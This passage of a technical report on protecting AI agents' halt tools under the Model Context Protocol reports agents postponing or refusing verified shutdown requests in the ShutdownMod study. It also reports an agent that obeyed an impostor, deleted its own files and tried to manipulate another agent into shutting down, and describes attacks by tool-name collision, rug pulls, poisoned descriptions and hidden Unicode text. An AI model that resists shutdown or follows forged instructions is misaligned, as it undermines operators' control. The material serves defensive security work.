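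Attackers can also deceive a real approver. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a proposal for safer approval dialogs, includes a case where the summary shown to the user comes from a label the attacker wrote. The summary matches the user's harmless request, so the user approves it, and the agent carries out a different, damaging action. When the dialog shows the actual action and its recipient, the same request ends in a refusal. This single case illustrates how the deception works but doesn't measure how often people would fall for it.

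The invoice company's tickets have this weakness if they contain only the agent's summary. If the control server also copies the old and new account numbers into the ticket directly from the supplier's records, the approver can see some facts that neither the agent nor the notes server has phrased.

### Stop requests from an impostor

An attacker could forge a stop request to delay a company's payments at the end of the month, or to end a run just before the agent checks something the attacker wants to hide. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, one agent accepted a forged stop request from a researcher who had changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match the name of the agent's owner. But in the channel where it had already refused this researcher's requests, the agent noticed that the account's permanent user ID had not changed and refused again.

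The researcher then opened a private channel under the false name. In the new channel, the agent had no record of the earlier exchange, took the name as proof of identity and began to prepare a shutdown. It also deleted its own memory and configuration files when the researcher asked. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the case doesn't show how often impersonation works.

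A forged request can also come from another agent. In a separate case, a researcher persuaded the same agent to follow rules in a document that the researcher could edit. After an edit, the agent emailed another agent and tried to manipulate it into shutting down.

### ShutdownMod

A digital signature could show who sent a request. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to signed stop requests. They cut off each recording of an agent at work partway through, inserted a stop request and observed what the model did next.

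The recordings covered 50 tasks or sessions each from SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). Seven models each received six versions of the request at ten points in every recording, for 63,000 evaluations. The versions were a plain request to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning about the token budget.

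The model's instructions identified the operator's key, and a controller outside the agent's task tools signed each request together with the task's identifier and the time. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse or ask for a signature check. If it asked for a check, the controller returned a verdict and the model could respond once more.

The models failed to comply with 0.8% of the requests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

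These figures count a failure only if the model postponed, refused or tried to carry on with the task. They leave out other replies that didn't register a stop, such as empty or malformed ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, the models registered a stop 90.3% of the time, so a harness that waited for one would not have received it in almost 10% of cases.

The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without any signature, named operator or way to check. Every model's non-compliance rate then rose on at least one of them. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rose from 11.7% to 47.5% and Fable 5's from 0% to 23.0%. Part of this increase comes from the scoring, because these runs counted every reply without a stop as a failure. The table gives a fairer comparison for Terminal-Bench 2, the share of replies that registered a stop, along with the results of a test with a forged stop request.

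| Model | Stopped, with signature check | Stopped, without check | Stopped for a forged request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |

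By this measure, Fable 5 lost 17 points instead of 23, and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped more often without the check. The extra protocol may have confused DeepSeek, since a fifth of its replies with the check contained neither a registered stop nor any work.

The wording of the request also mattered. Without the check, Fable 5 failed to comply with 70% of the budget warnings on Terminal-Bench 2 but only 4% of the overseer's emergency halts. The budget warnings account for about half of its failures there. They told the agent to stop, but some models seem to have taken them as a reason to hurry. In the runs with the check, Kimi K3 responded to one with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

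### Why obedience and caution pull against each other

For the forgeries in the last column, Biyani and colleagues placed the overseer's emergency halt inside data that the agent reads during a task, such as a spreadsheet file, a piece of code or a database result. The operator hadn't sent it, so the agent should have kept working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 26 times out of 32 and Qwen 3.8 27B never did, although with so few attempts Qwen's true rate could be as high as about 11%. Apart from DeepSeek, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests also stopped most readily for forged ones.

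Without a signature, a model can judge a stop request only by its content and where it appears. If a forger copied a genuine request word for word and delivered it by the same route, the model would receive the same input and stop just as often as it would for the genuine one. Training the model to be more obedient or more suspicious would affect both cases equally. To tell the two apart, the model needs evidence that the forger can't copy.

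The forged requests in this test differed from genuine ones in that they were inside files, and this evidently affected how some models responded. Fable 5 stopped for 96% of genuine, unsigned requests for the same emergency halt, but for only one of 32 forgeries. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each stopped for every genuine, unsigned request and for five forgeries. For these models, the conflict was milder than their overall stop rates suggest.

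The notes server might forge a more convincing request than a data file can, because it can put any text at the end of a tool result. The genuine requests on Terminal-Bench 2 also arrived at the end of the terminal's output. It is unknown whether the models would still have told the forged request from a genuine one.

An operator also has to weigh missed stops against false ones. For the invoice agent, a missed stop does far more harm than a false one, which is a reason to stop first and check the request afterwards. That works only if stopping pauses the run and keeps its records. The agent that trusted an impostor on Discord deleted its memory files, and a later identity check would not have brought them back. Stopping for anyone who asks also lets an attacker keep the agent from ever finishing its work. For an agent that dispatches ambulances, a false stop could be as harmful as a missed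 one.

### What the signature check leaves open

*ShutdownMod* never tested an invalid signature. The operator's key signed every request in the main runs, and according to the appendix, every check the controller accepted on the two benchmarks came back as verified. Forged requests appeared only in runs without a signature check, so the study can't show whether agents would use one to reject a forgery.

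On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped for 99.7% of requests but used the check to verify only 6.9%, so it would probably have stopped for many forged requests as well. Fable 5 verified 83.1%, which would protect it better if it ignored requests that failed the check. Each request also included a line stating that the operator had signed it. A forger could copy that line, and a model that doesn't check might trust it.

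Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant replies came after a successful check, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2. These failures were few. Even Qwen, which had the highest non-compliance rate on SWE-chat, disobeyed 5.4% of the requests it had verified there. In one SWE-bench case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it.

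Non-compliance was not always resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies for which the researchers could assign a reason, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In a few replies across the three sets, the agent blamed an invalid signature, although every signature was valid.

The tests also did not shut down any live process. The researchers replayed recorded work and blocked any command the models issued, so a registered stop was only the model's answer. The models may have behaved differently because the situation looked like a test. Two other language models judged the benchmark transcripts very likely to come from evaluations, and the SWE-chat transcripts less likely.

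### Where to check the signature

In *ShutdownMod*, the controller handled the signature check itself, so no tool server could describe, imitate or answer for it. An operator who uses MCP might instead offer the check as an ordinary tool on the control server, perhaps called `verify_stop`. That tool would need the same protection as `halt_task`, though this is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. The host would list and route `verify_stop` like any other tool, so a poisoned description could discourage the agent from using it, tool retrieval could leave it off the short list, and a look-alike could take its calls.

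A look-alike `verify_stop` could approve a forged stop request or reject a genuine one. If it rejected a genuine request, the agent would ignore the operator while following its security instructions correctly. For the invoice agent, this error is more dangerous than approving a forged request.

It is safer for the host to check the signature before the message reaches the model, hold back any request that fails, and alert the operator. The host should also check the request's task identifier and timestamp, because an attacker could otherwise reuse a genuine request from an earlier run. *MCP-SafetyBench* includes replay attacks of this general kind. Once the host has verified a stop request, it can end the run itself, since there is little reason to leave the decision to the model.

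## Reserved names for control tools

A reserved namespace is a set of tool names that only the host or a named owner may register. Reserving `halt_task` prevents the notes server from taking over the name and receiving calls meant for the operator's control server. The host can carry out the operator's stop request by itself, but it can't detect that forty bank accounts have changed, so the agent has to notice that and call `halt_task`.

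### What MCP asks of hosts

Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, a tool's name should be unique within its server. Two servers can still both offer `halt_task`, so a host that combines their tools should have a way to tell them apart, such as putting a server identifier before each name. The host shouldn't rely on the name a server gives itself, because another server can use the same one. These are all recommendations, and none of the specification's binding rules, which use the word "must", requires a host to deal with duplicate names.

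The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification had the same naming rules but no advice about duplicates across servers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of differences between the two versions, omits the new advice, so a developer who updates a host from that list could easily miss it.

In the July version, servers should also attach their name and version to every result, instead of identifying themselves in a handshake when the connection opens. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), hosts should not rely on this information for security decisions, because the server writes it and the protocol doesn't verify it. The notes server could put the control server's name on a false confirmation, and a dashboard that displayed the name would make the message more convincing. The host should instead record which connection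 the result came through.

### How a host can reserve a name

A host could protect the invoice agent's halt tool as follows:

1. The operator gives each server an identifier in the host's configuration: `control`, `files` and `notes`. The host refuses to start if two servers have the same one.
2. The operator ties `control` to one particular server, for example by its web address or the command that launches it. The host gives that identifier to no other server.
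3. When the host fetches a server's tools, it puts the server's identifier and two underscores in front of each name.
4. The host enters each full name in a table, along with the tool's original name and the connection it came from. If the name is already there, the host rejects the second tool and alerts the operator.
5. When the model calls a tool, the host looks up the full name and sends the call over the connection in the table. If the name isn't there, the host reports an error and doesn't guess at a similar one.

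The table shows what happens when the notes server tries to copy the halt tool.

| Server | Name it publishes | Name the model sees | Server that gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | `halt_task` | `control__halt_task` | Control |
| Notes | `halt_task` | `notes__halt_task` | Notes |
| Notes | `control__halt_task` | `notes__control__halt_task` | Notes |

The host puts `notes__` in front of every tool name the notes server publishes, so the servers' load order no longer matters. It did matter when Cursor ran the first tool with a matching name. The host has to repeat steps 3 and 4 whenever a tool list changes, because a server can add tools during a run.

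The model could still choose `notes__halt_task`. To prevent this, the host can refuse any tool from another server if the tool's unprefixed name is `halt_task` or `escalate_to_human`. Few harmless tools have these names, but reserving a common name such as `stop` would block many.

An operator could also build the halt tool into the host, so that no server has to supply it. According to a bug report on the website of Drupal, a system for managing web content, Claude Code starts the name of every MCP tool with `mcp__`. In a host with that rule, only the built-in tool could have the plain name `halt_task`.

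Some companies connect the host to a single gateway, which passes calls on to the servers behind it. The host is then connected to only one server, and the gateway has to add the prefixes and route the calls. *MCP Apps Spec Enhancement Proposal* explains that when an app displayed inside the host calls a tool by its original name, the gateway can't determine which server should receive the call. It proposes that the host attach the missing information. The invoice company could avoid this problem for its halt tool by connecting the control server directly to the host.

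Operators can also check the routing from outside the host. Since July, calls to servers over the web carry the tool's name in a header, as an example in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement shows. A firewall could log every call to `halt_task` without reading the rest of the message. It would have to log the server's address too, because the header contains the server's own name for the tool, without the host's prefix.

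### When two tools get the same full name

Prefixes fail if two different tools can get the same full name. This happened in WeKnora, a framework for analysing documents, which joined the server's name and the tool's name with a single underscore. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30856* (2026), a public record of the flaw, reports that a malicious server could register a tool that overwrote a legitimate one. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.3.0.

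A single underscore is an ambiguous separator between server and tool names because the names can contain underscores. The control server's `halt_task` and a tool called `task` on a server called `control_halt` would both become `control_halt_task`. FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, also uses a single underscore (*namespace*). This is safe only if whoever chooses the prefixes avoids such overlaps.

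A double underscore separates server and tool names more reliably than a single one. `control__halt_task` contains only one double underscore, so it can only come from a server called `control` and a tool called `halt_task`. Combined names can still be ambiguous if a server or tool name starts or ends with an underscore. A tool called `save` on a server called `notes_` and a tool called `_save` on a server called `notes` would both become `notes___save`.

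A host can avoid the ambiguity by storing the server and the tool as two separate fields. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI does this, but Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Tool Namespace Unification* (2026) describes a bug in versions before 0.121.0. Codex stored tools that the model had found through a search in a different format from tools it had loaded at the start, so some calls failed silently. With such a bug, an agent might find a halt tool through a search and be unable to call it, which is another reason to load control tools from the start. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) explains that the fix registers every MCP tool under the server's identifier from the user's configuration file, much as the design above does.

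Hosts also differ in how they handle duplicate names. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Cursor's forum about misrouted calls, a user suggests storing the full names in a lookup table and raising an error if one appears twice. Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, keeps both tools and renames the second, so that another `halt_task` becomes `alt_1_halt_task` (*Class DefaultMcpToolNamePrefixGenerator*). The first server to register the name therefore keeps it. If that were the notes server, an agent told to call `halt_task` would call the wrong tool every time. A reservation therefore has to assign the name before any server connects.

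### Capital letters, look-alike characters and titles

The specification recommends treating tool names as case-sensitive, so `halt_task` and `Halt_Task` are different tools. Some hosts erase such differences. The code in Docs.rs' *lash-plugin-mcp 0.1.0-alpha.40*, part of a program for running agents, changes names to lower case and replaces each run of punctuation with one underscore, so servers called `Control` and `control` would share a prefix. A host can safely simplify names this way to check for clashes, as long as it rejects any it finds and routes calls by the exact name.

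The recommended characters for tool names are the unaccented letters A to Z in either case, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. A host that enforces this list keeps out look-alike letters from other alphabets. MCP's official Python kit includes a checker, *tool_name_validation*, which reports whether a name follows the rules and lists warnings, but the host still has to decide to reject the tool. Even within the permitted characters, a person might mistake the digit 1 for a lower-case L.

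Prefixes make names longer, which can cause errors. The specification recommends a maximum of 128 characters, but the Drupal bug report describes requests that failed because Claude Code's prefix pushed a tool's name past a limit of 64. `mcp__control__halt_task` has 23 characters, well below both limits. A host that truncates long names could make two of them identical, so it should check for duplicates afterwards.

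People may never see the prefix. A server can give a tool a display title, and the official Model Context Protocol schema puts that title ahead of the tool's name. The notes server could therefore offer a tool with the title "Halt task" and a stop-sign icon. As Fenner explains in *agent*, a code change for the Zed editor, Zed adds a prefix to the names it sends to the model but shows users the name the server chose. A user could approve a call or read a log without learning which server was involved.

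The Agent Client Protocol, which connects agents to applications such as code editors, has a similar problem because a tool call's title alone doesn't identify the tool. In *Tool Call Name*, benbrandt proposes adding the tool's actual name to each call. For a halt tool, the display should also include the server's identifier from the host's configuration. The host could also mark control tools with a symbol that no server can supply.

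### Naming proposals and their status

Developers have proposed several changes to the naming rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The best known is *Specify format for tool names* (SEP-986). It called for names to be unique "within their namespace" but did not define a namespace or specify who could own one. Its security section states only that a standard format adds no new risks. That's probably true, but a standard format doesn't prevent name collisions either.

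| Proposal or rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-986 | Format of tool names | Final; in the specification since November 2025, with changes |
| Pull request 701 | Advice to add prefixes | Merged; a recommendation only |
| RFC 334 | A namespace field for each tool | Absent from the July 2026 schema |
| Reserved metadata prefixes | Extra data attached to messages and tools | In the July 2026 specification |
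| Registry namespaces | Names of published servers | In use in the official MCP registry |

The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for November confirms that SEP-986's guidance entered the specification. The adopted rules differ from the proposal, which limited names to 64 characters and allowed slashes. Nick Carter's *The Research*, a personal web page about tool collisions, describes the two proposals in the next rows. A namespace field alone would not protect a halt tool, because each server writes its own tool definitions and the notes server could enter `control` in that field.

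The names MCP reserves for its own use are for metadata fields, not tools. A field's name can start with a prefix that resembles a reversed web address, and MCP reserves any prefix whose second part is `mcp` or `modelcontextprotocol`. For example, `com.mcp.tools/` is reserved but `com.example.mcp/` is free. This rule helps honest developers avoid clashes, but a hostile server can break it. A list of reserved tool names would have the same weakness, although it would give every host the same names to enforce.

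The official MCP registry, a public catalogue of MCP servers, ties each server's name to a web domain or a GitHub account. This helps an operator see who published a server before connecting it. The registry doesn't tie down the names of a server's tools, so a publisher with a verified domain can still offer a tool called `halt_task`. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can also publish servers under that publisher's name.

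MCP's steering committee discussed a more flexible approach in May 2025. According to notes in the GitHub discussion *Guidance for building servers that act as proxy clients to many servers*, each host could attach servers at paths it chooses, as some operating systems do with disks. One participant worried that renaming tools could change how the model behaves. The invoice company should therefore keep the identifier `control` once it has tested the agent with it, and use the full name `control__halt_task` in the agent's instructions.

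### Why a server can't label its own halt tool

Letting a server label its own halt tool might be simpler than reserving a name, but an untrusted server could mislabel a tool. Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has similar labels, called annotations, which indicate, for instance, that a tool only reads data or might delete something. In a March 2026 post, MCP's maintainers explain that annotations are only hints because an untrusted server can lie, so hosts must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

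A halt label would have the same problem, because the notes server could put it on its own tool. The host would then need a way to determine which server to trust. If the host's configuration already marked the control server as trusted, the host could use that configuration to find the halt tool and wouldn't need the label.

A false label could also do harm if the host gave halt tools special treatment. The maintainers note that a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive, and that hosts may ask the user to confirm destructive calls. If an operator forgot to annotate `halt_task`, the agent's attempt to stop might have to wait for approval. The host could sensibly exempt the halt tool from confirmation, but it should grant the exemption only to `control__halt_task`. If the exemption depended on a label, the notes server could label a harmful tool as a halt tool and run it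 without approval.

The maintainers suggest asking whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong, but a contract has to be true. The maintainers think the software that runs the tools or controls access to them should enforce contracts. A halt label would be a contract. In March, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one named `trustedHint`. The July schema still has only the original annotations.

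The maintainers recommend custom metadata where the same organisation runs both the server and the host. The invoice company could use it to label which of the control server's tools end a run and which call a human, and configure the host to ignore these labels on tools from any other server.

### What a reserved name leaves open

In the first section's notation, a reserved name raises r, the probability that the host sends the call to the right server. Suppose the agent calls `halt_task` in 80% of the cases where it should, so c is 0.8, but a name collision sends every call to the notes server, so r is 0 and no halt succeeds. If every other step works, reserving the name raises the chance of success to 0.8. Now suppose there is no collision, but in half of the cases where the agent would have called `halt_task`, it calls a tool with a different name on the notes server instead. This lowers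 c to 0.4, and the chance of success is 0.4 with or without the reservation.

Carter gives an everyday example of the second problem. When a user tells an agent to remember something, the agent may have to choose between one server's `capture_thought` and another's `capture_note`. Both have prefixes, but the agent can't tell from them which tool the user meant. Microsoft's researchers describe a similar choice for an agent that could work with GitHub through a web browser, the command line or an MCP server. A change made through one of these might not show up in another.

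The host writes the prefix, so the model can rely on it to identify where a tool comes from. The operator can then instruct the agent that only `control__halt_task` ends the run. Nobody appears to have measured how much this helps. Cursor already attached server names to tools in the 2025 tests described earlier, yet its agent used the imitations in Yang and colleagues' later tests. However, that agent had no instructions about which server to prefer.

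Reserving a name does not restrict tool descriptions, so a tool called `notes__save` can still carry a false rule about when the agent may stop. If a faulty update to the control server changed the description of the reserved tool `halt_task`, the host would pass the new text to the model under the same trusted name.

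## Signed and pinned tool definitions

An operator who has reserved the name `halt_task` still needs to know that the tool's definition is the one they approved. A digital signature lets the host check who wrote a tool definition and whether anyone has altered it since. Pinning means recording a fingerprint of the approved definition and rejecting any later version that differs. The host can run both checks before the model reads the definition, so neither depends on the model's judgement.

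### Hashes, signatures and canonical form

The fingerprint is a hash. SHA-256, the most common hash function, turns a text of any length into a number that programs usually display as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so a host that stores the hash of a definition can detect any change to it.

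A signature shows who wrote the text, which a hash can't do because anyone can compute one. As with signed stop requests, the author signs with a private key and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. The host has to get the public key from a source it trusts. If it accepted whatever key the notes server sent with a definition, any definition the notes server signed would pass.

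MCP servers send tool definitions as JSON, a text format that can represent the same data in several ways. One program may put the name before the description and another after it. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed security layer for MCP, gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as 1 and Python as 1.0. These differences don't affect what the definition means, but they change its hash and invalidate its signature. The signer and the host therefore both convert the definition to a canonical form before signing or checking it. The usual method, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and writes numbers in a standard way, but leaves the words of the description unchanged.

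Write d for the definition a server sends, C(d) for its canonical form, H for the hash function, σ for the signature and h for the pinned hash. The host accepts the definition if

Verify(public key, C(d), σ) = true and H(C(d)) = h

Small mistakes in this process can make a genuine definition fail verification. *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026) describes the signing format of a program called Assay, which adds a short label and the label's length to the text before signing it. The specification gives this length as 35 bytes in one place and 38 in another. The correct length is 35, so a developer who used 38 would produce signatures that a correct host rejects.

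### The life of a signed halt tool

For the invoice company, the whole process could look like this:

1. **Publish.** The operator writes the definition of `halt_task` for the control server.
2. **Sign.** The operator signs its canonical form with a private key stored on a different machine from the control server.
3. **Verify.** The host fetches the definition and checks the signature with a public key from its own configuration.
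4. **Approve.** A person reads the complete definition exactly as the model will receive it.
5. **Pin.** The host stores the hash together with the tool's name and the server's identifier, `control`.
6. **Recheck.** Whenever the host loads the tool list, it computes the hash again and compares it with the pin before it passes anything to the model.
7. **Reject or re-approve.** If the hash has changed, the host keeps the new text away from the model until somebody has read and approved it.

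A company with a single host could skip the signature for its own halt tool, because the operator can put the correct hash in the host's configuration. Signatures are more useful when one team publishes a halt tool for dozens of hosts. Each host can then confirm that an update came from that team, even if it has never had the tool before.

### Changes after approval

In a rug pull, a tool's provider gets approval for a harmless tool and then changes it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a hypothetical desktop wallpaper tool that later starts uploading the user's financial documents. Its provider leaves the version number unchanged so that the host doesn't ask for approval again.

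Microsoft (2026), published on 30 June by the company's incident response team, describes this kind of attack and explains how to detect and contain it with Microsoft's security products. *Poisoned MCP Tool Descriptions Leak Agent Data* (2026), a summary by the AI security vendor Waxell, says the scenario involves a finance team that uses an outside service to add information to invoices. The team had approved the tool months earlier without a deep review. An attacker then changed the tool's description to include a hidden instruction to collect unpaid invoices, and the change didn't trigger a new approval. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* adds that the data leaves through a tool call that looks normal. The scenario isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen.

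MCP lets a server notify the host that its tool list has changed. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* explains that the notice exists so that the host can replace an outdated list. The notice doesn't require the host to ask the user for approval again, and a hostile server can withhold it.

Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) has also required servers to state how long a host may reuse a tool list. The proposal behind this rule, Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, calls this lifetime an estimate and lets a server change its tools before the lifetime ends. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the documentation for the protocol's Python SDK, says the host can ignore the lifetime and gives its default as zero.

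If a host follows the lifetime that a server sets for its tool list, the server controls how often the host checks the pin. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project on pinning, the developer jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that changed a tool after its first approval and gave its tool list a five-minute lifetime. The host had twelve chances to call a tool, 30 seconds apart.

| Host's rule | Times it fetched the list | Occasions when it would have called the changed tool | Time until it noticed |
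|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the server's lifetime | 2 | 9 | 5 minutes |
| Wait at most one minute | 6 | 1 | 1 minute |
| Fetch before every call | 12 | 0 | 30 seconds |

The Python kit limits the lifetime to 24 hours, so a server could delay the check by up to a day.

This delay matters less for an attack that discourages halting. While the host uses its stored list, the model still gets the approved descriptions, so a new false rule about stopping can't affect it. The host receives the rule only when it fetches a fresh list, and it checks the pins then. The delay is more dangerous if the server has also changed what the tool does. But a server can change a tool's behaviour without changing its definition, and checking the pins more often wouldn't reveal that.

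### Four designs for signing and pinning

Bhatt and colleagues' Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) has the provider sign each version of a tool. Any change requires a new signed version, which the user has to approve. The host can get the provider's public key bundled with its own software, from a trusted registry, or through a system of certificates. ETDI can also include a hash of the formal description of the service behind the tool, so that changing the description triggers a new approval. If a server offers an older version than the approved one, the paper's simplified sample code logs a warning and leaves the decision to a policy, but as written it then accepts the older version and saves it as approved.

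SEP-1766, a proposed change to MCP, would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash, or digest, for every tool. *ADR-004* (2026) records the decision to implement the proposal in MCP Hangar, a program for managing MCP servers, without waiting for MCP to adopt it. A digest from the server doesn't show that a tool is safe, because a hostile server can publish a correct digest for a hostile definition. The digest becomes useful when the host compares it with an approved value. The host should also compute the digest itself, because otherwise a server could send new text with the old digest.

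Sharif's draft combines signatures with pins. The tool's author signs the definition, and a "trust authority" confirms which key belongs to which author. Companies can run their own trust authority. The draft has five trust levels (0 to 4) and requires signatures on tool definitions only at levels 3 and 4. If a pinned tool changes, the default at levels 1 and 2 is to alert the user, and the default at levels 3 and 4 is to reject the tool.

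Assay's format works offline. Each host has a policy file listing the keys it trusts, and the program reports different results for a missing signature, a valid signature from an unknown key, and an invalid signature.

| Design | What it covers | Who holds the private key | First contact | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | Name, description, input and output schemas, version, permissions | The tool's provider | Checks the signature, then asks the user | 2025 research proposal with demonstration code |
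| SEP-1766 | A digest of each tool | MCP Hangar's account mentions no key | MCP Hangar waits for an administrator's approval | Open proposal on 1 May 2026 |
| Sharif's draft | Name, description, input schema, author's web address | The tool's author | Checks the signature, then pins the tool automatically | Individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), with an expiry date of 14 September 2026 |
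| Assay | The whole definition except the signature field | Whoever signs the tool | Accepts the tool if its key is on the host's list | January 2026 draft, with a command-line program |

None of these was an adopted standard at the dates in the table. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, the body that publishes many internet standards, and submission does not imply the IETF's approval. Sharif's design would also need revision, because it negotiates security settings during the connection's opening handshake, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed in July.

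The designs differ most in how they handle a tool definition the host hasn't seen before. Sharif's draft automatically pins the first validly signed definition the host sees, an approach known as trust on first use. If that definition is already hostile, the pin preserves the hostile text. MCP Hangar's developers rejected automatic pinning as a security risk for this reason or a similar one.

Signatures also protect a host only if it requires them. Under Sharif's draft, a host may connect without any checks to a server that doesn't support signing, and Assay accepts an unsigned definition unless the policy requires a signature. The notes server could avoid both checks by not signing its tools. MCP Hangar has a similar setting that can allow, warn about or block servers without digests.

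Two of these designs have at least partly working programs, but no published test seems to measure how many attacks any of the designs stops. The best measurements come from jkelly-dev1's test of pinning in general.

### Which fields the hash should cover

The test included five tools, with eight harmful and three harmless changes to their definitions. It compared 20 ways of computing the hash, five of which are shown in the table. They varied in the fields they covered and how they prepared the text. Text clean-up means removing invisible characters and standardising spaces and variant letter forms before hashing.

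| What the hash covers | Harmful changes caught, of 8 | False alarms, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description, with text clean-up | 1 | 0 |
| Name and description | 2 | 1 |
| Every field that MCP defines | 6 | 1 |
| Everything the server sent, with text clean-up | 6 | 0 |
| Everything the server sent | 7 | 1 |

The first row represents a pin that covers only what an approval dialog shows the user. This pin misses changes such as a new display title, a new input field, and altered hints that can determine whether the host asks for confirmation. In each comparison, text clean-up removed one false alarm, caused by a spacing change, but missed one more attack.

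All 20 methods missed an edit to a schema that the tool's definition linked to at another web address. The definition stayed the same, so its hash did too. A host can avoid this problem by refusing to pin definitions that refer to outside documents.

The score of one in eight is weak evidence of how well such pins work in practice, because it partly reflects the author's choice of changes, five of which were in fields that the dialog doesn't show. By elimination, the one change that every hash of the description caught was an ordinary edit to the description's words, and a false rule about stopping would normally be an edit of this kind. Even a simple pin would therefore catch the most obvious attack on the invoice agent, provided the attacker made the change after approval.

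The test also allows a rough estimate of how the four designs would compare, based on which fields each format covers. Sharif's signature covers the name, description and input schema, so it would probably catch four of the eight changes. Assay signs the whole definition and should catch seven.

Models may never receive some of the fields that a simple pin misses. In a further test, jkelly-dev1 made 120 calls to two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with five of the harmful changes. Anthropic's interface rejected any tool definition with fields other than a name, description and input schema, so the host would have to drop the other fields or copy them into the description. Most changes had no clear effect on either model. The main exception added an outside address to a tool's input schema. Claude refused the task in all six attempts, while GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool in all six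 but never filled in the new address. With only six attempts per case, a change that seemed to have no effect could still work up to about 46% of the time.

Fields that the model doesn't see can still matter for a halt tool. As the previous section described, the wrong hints can make a halt wait for approval, and another tool's title can imitate the halt tool. It is safest to hash everything the server sent, including fields that MCP doesn't define. The host has to compute the hash from the original message, because MCP's Python SDK discards unknown fields when it reads a definition.

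### Text that the approver can't see

Pinning assumes that the person who approved a definition saw what the model would receive. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* tested this assumption against eight ways a malicious server can plant hostile content. In all eight, the content reached the text a host would give to a model. Four got past a simple keyword filter. One of those four was also invisible in a simulated approval dialog because it used characters that fonts don't display but a model can still read.

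The finding is plausible but narrow. The researcher got the same results with three software libraries for building servers, which confirms that the hidden text gets through. But hosts display the dialogs, and the study didn't test any commercial host's dialog. It used a program that removed invisible characters to simulate one, and so assumed that real dialogs don't show them. The study also didn't test whether models follow the hidden text.

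The study also reports that MCP did not force a new approval in any of the eight cases. Only one case involved a definition that changed after approval, so this is a single observation, although it is consistent with the protocol's requirements.

An author can sign a tool definition that contains hidden text, so a signature alone doesn't protect against it. The approval dialog has to show a visible marker for every character it can't display, or the host has to reject definitions that contain such characters. Rejecting them is easy for `halt_task`, because the operator can write its definition in plain letters and punctuation. For other tools, it could block some legitimate descriptions, since Persian and a few other languages use invisible characters for correct spelling.

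Cleaning up a tool description before hashing it makes pinning less reliable. One of jkelly-dev1's eight changes added characters that alter the order in which the description's text appears on screen. The clean-up deleted those characters before the hash was computed, so the pin still matched. A host should use clean-up to look for suspicious text, but compute the hash from the original.

### What a valid signature leaves unproven

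A valid signature shows that a particular key holder approved a particular text, but not that the text is honest or that the tool does what the text describes. Sharif states this limit and warns developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. The table shows how signatures and pins would respond in different situations.

| Situation | Signature check | Pin |
|---|---|---|
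| Someone without the key edits a definition | Fails | Reports a change |
| The author signs a hostile update | Passes | Reports a change |
| The definition was hostile when the operator approved it | Passes | Matches |
| A server returns an older signed version | Passes | Reports a change |
| Another server copies a signed definition | Passes, unless the host also checks where it came from | Matches only if the pin isn't tied to the right server |
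| The definition stays the same but the tool's behaviour changes | Passes | Matches |

Signing and pinning the halt tool protects its own wording but doesn't stop another tool's description from discouraging its use. Suppose the invoice company signs and pins `halt_task` but doesn't check the notes server's tools. The notes server then updates its `save` tool's description to include a false rule about when the agent may stop. The definition of `halt_task` still passes every check, but the model reads it alongside the false rule. A signature check on `save` wouldn't catch the change if the notes server's owner had signed it.

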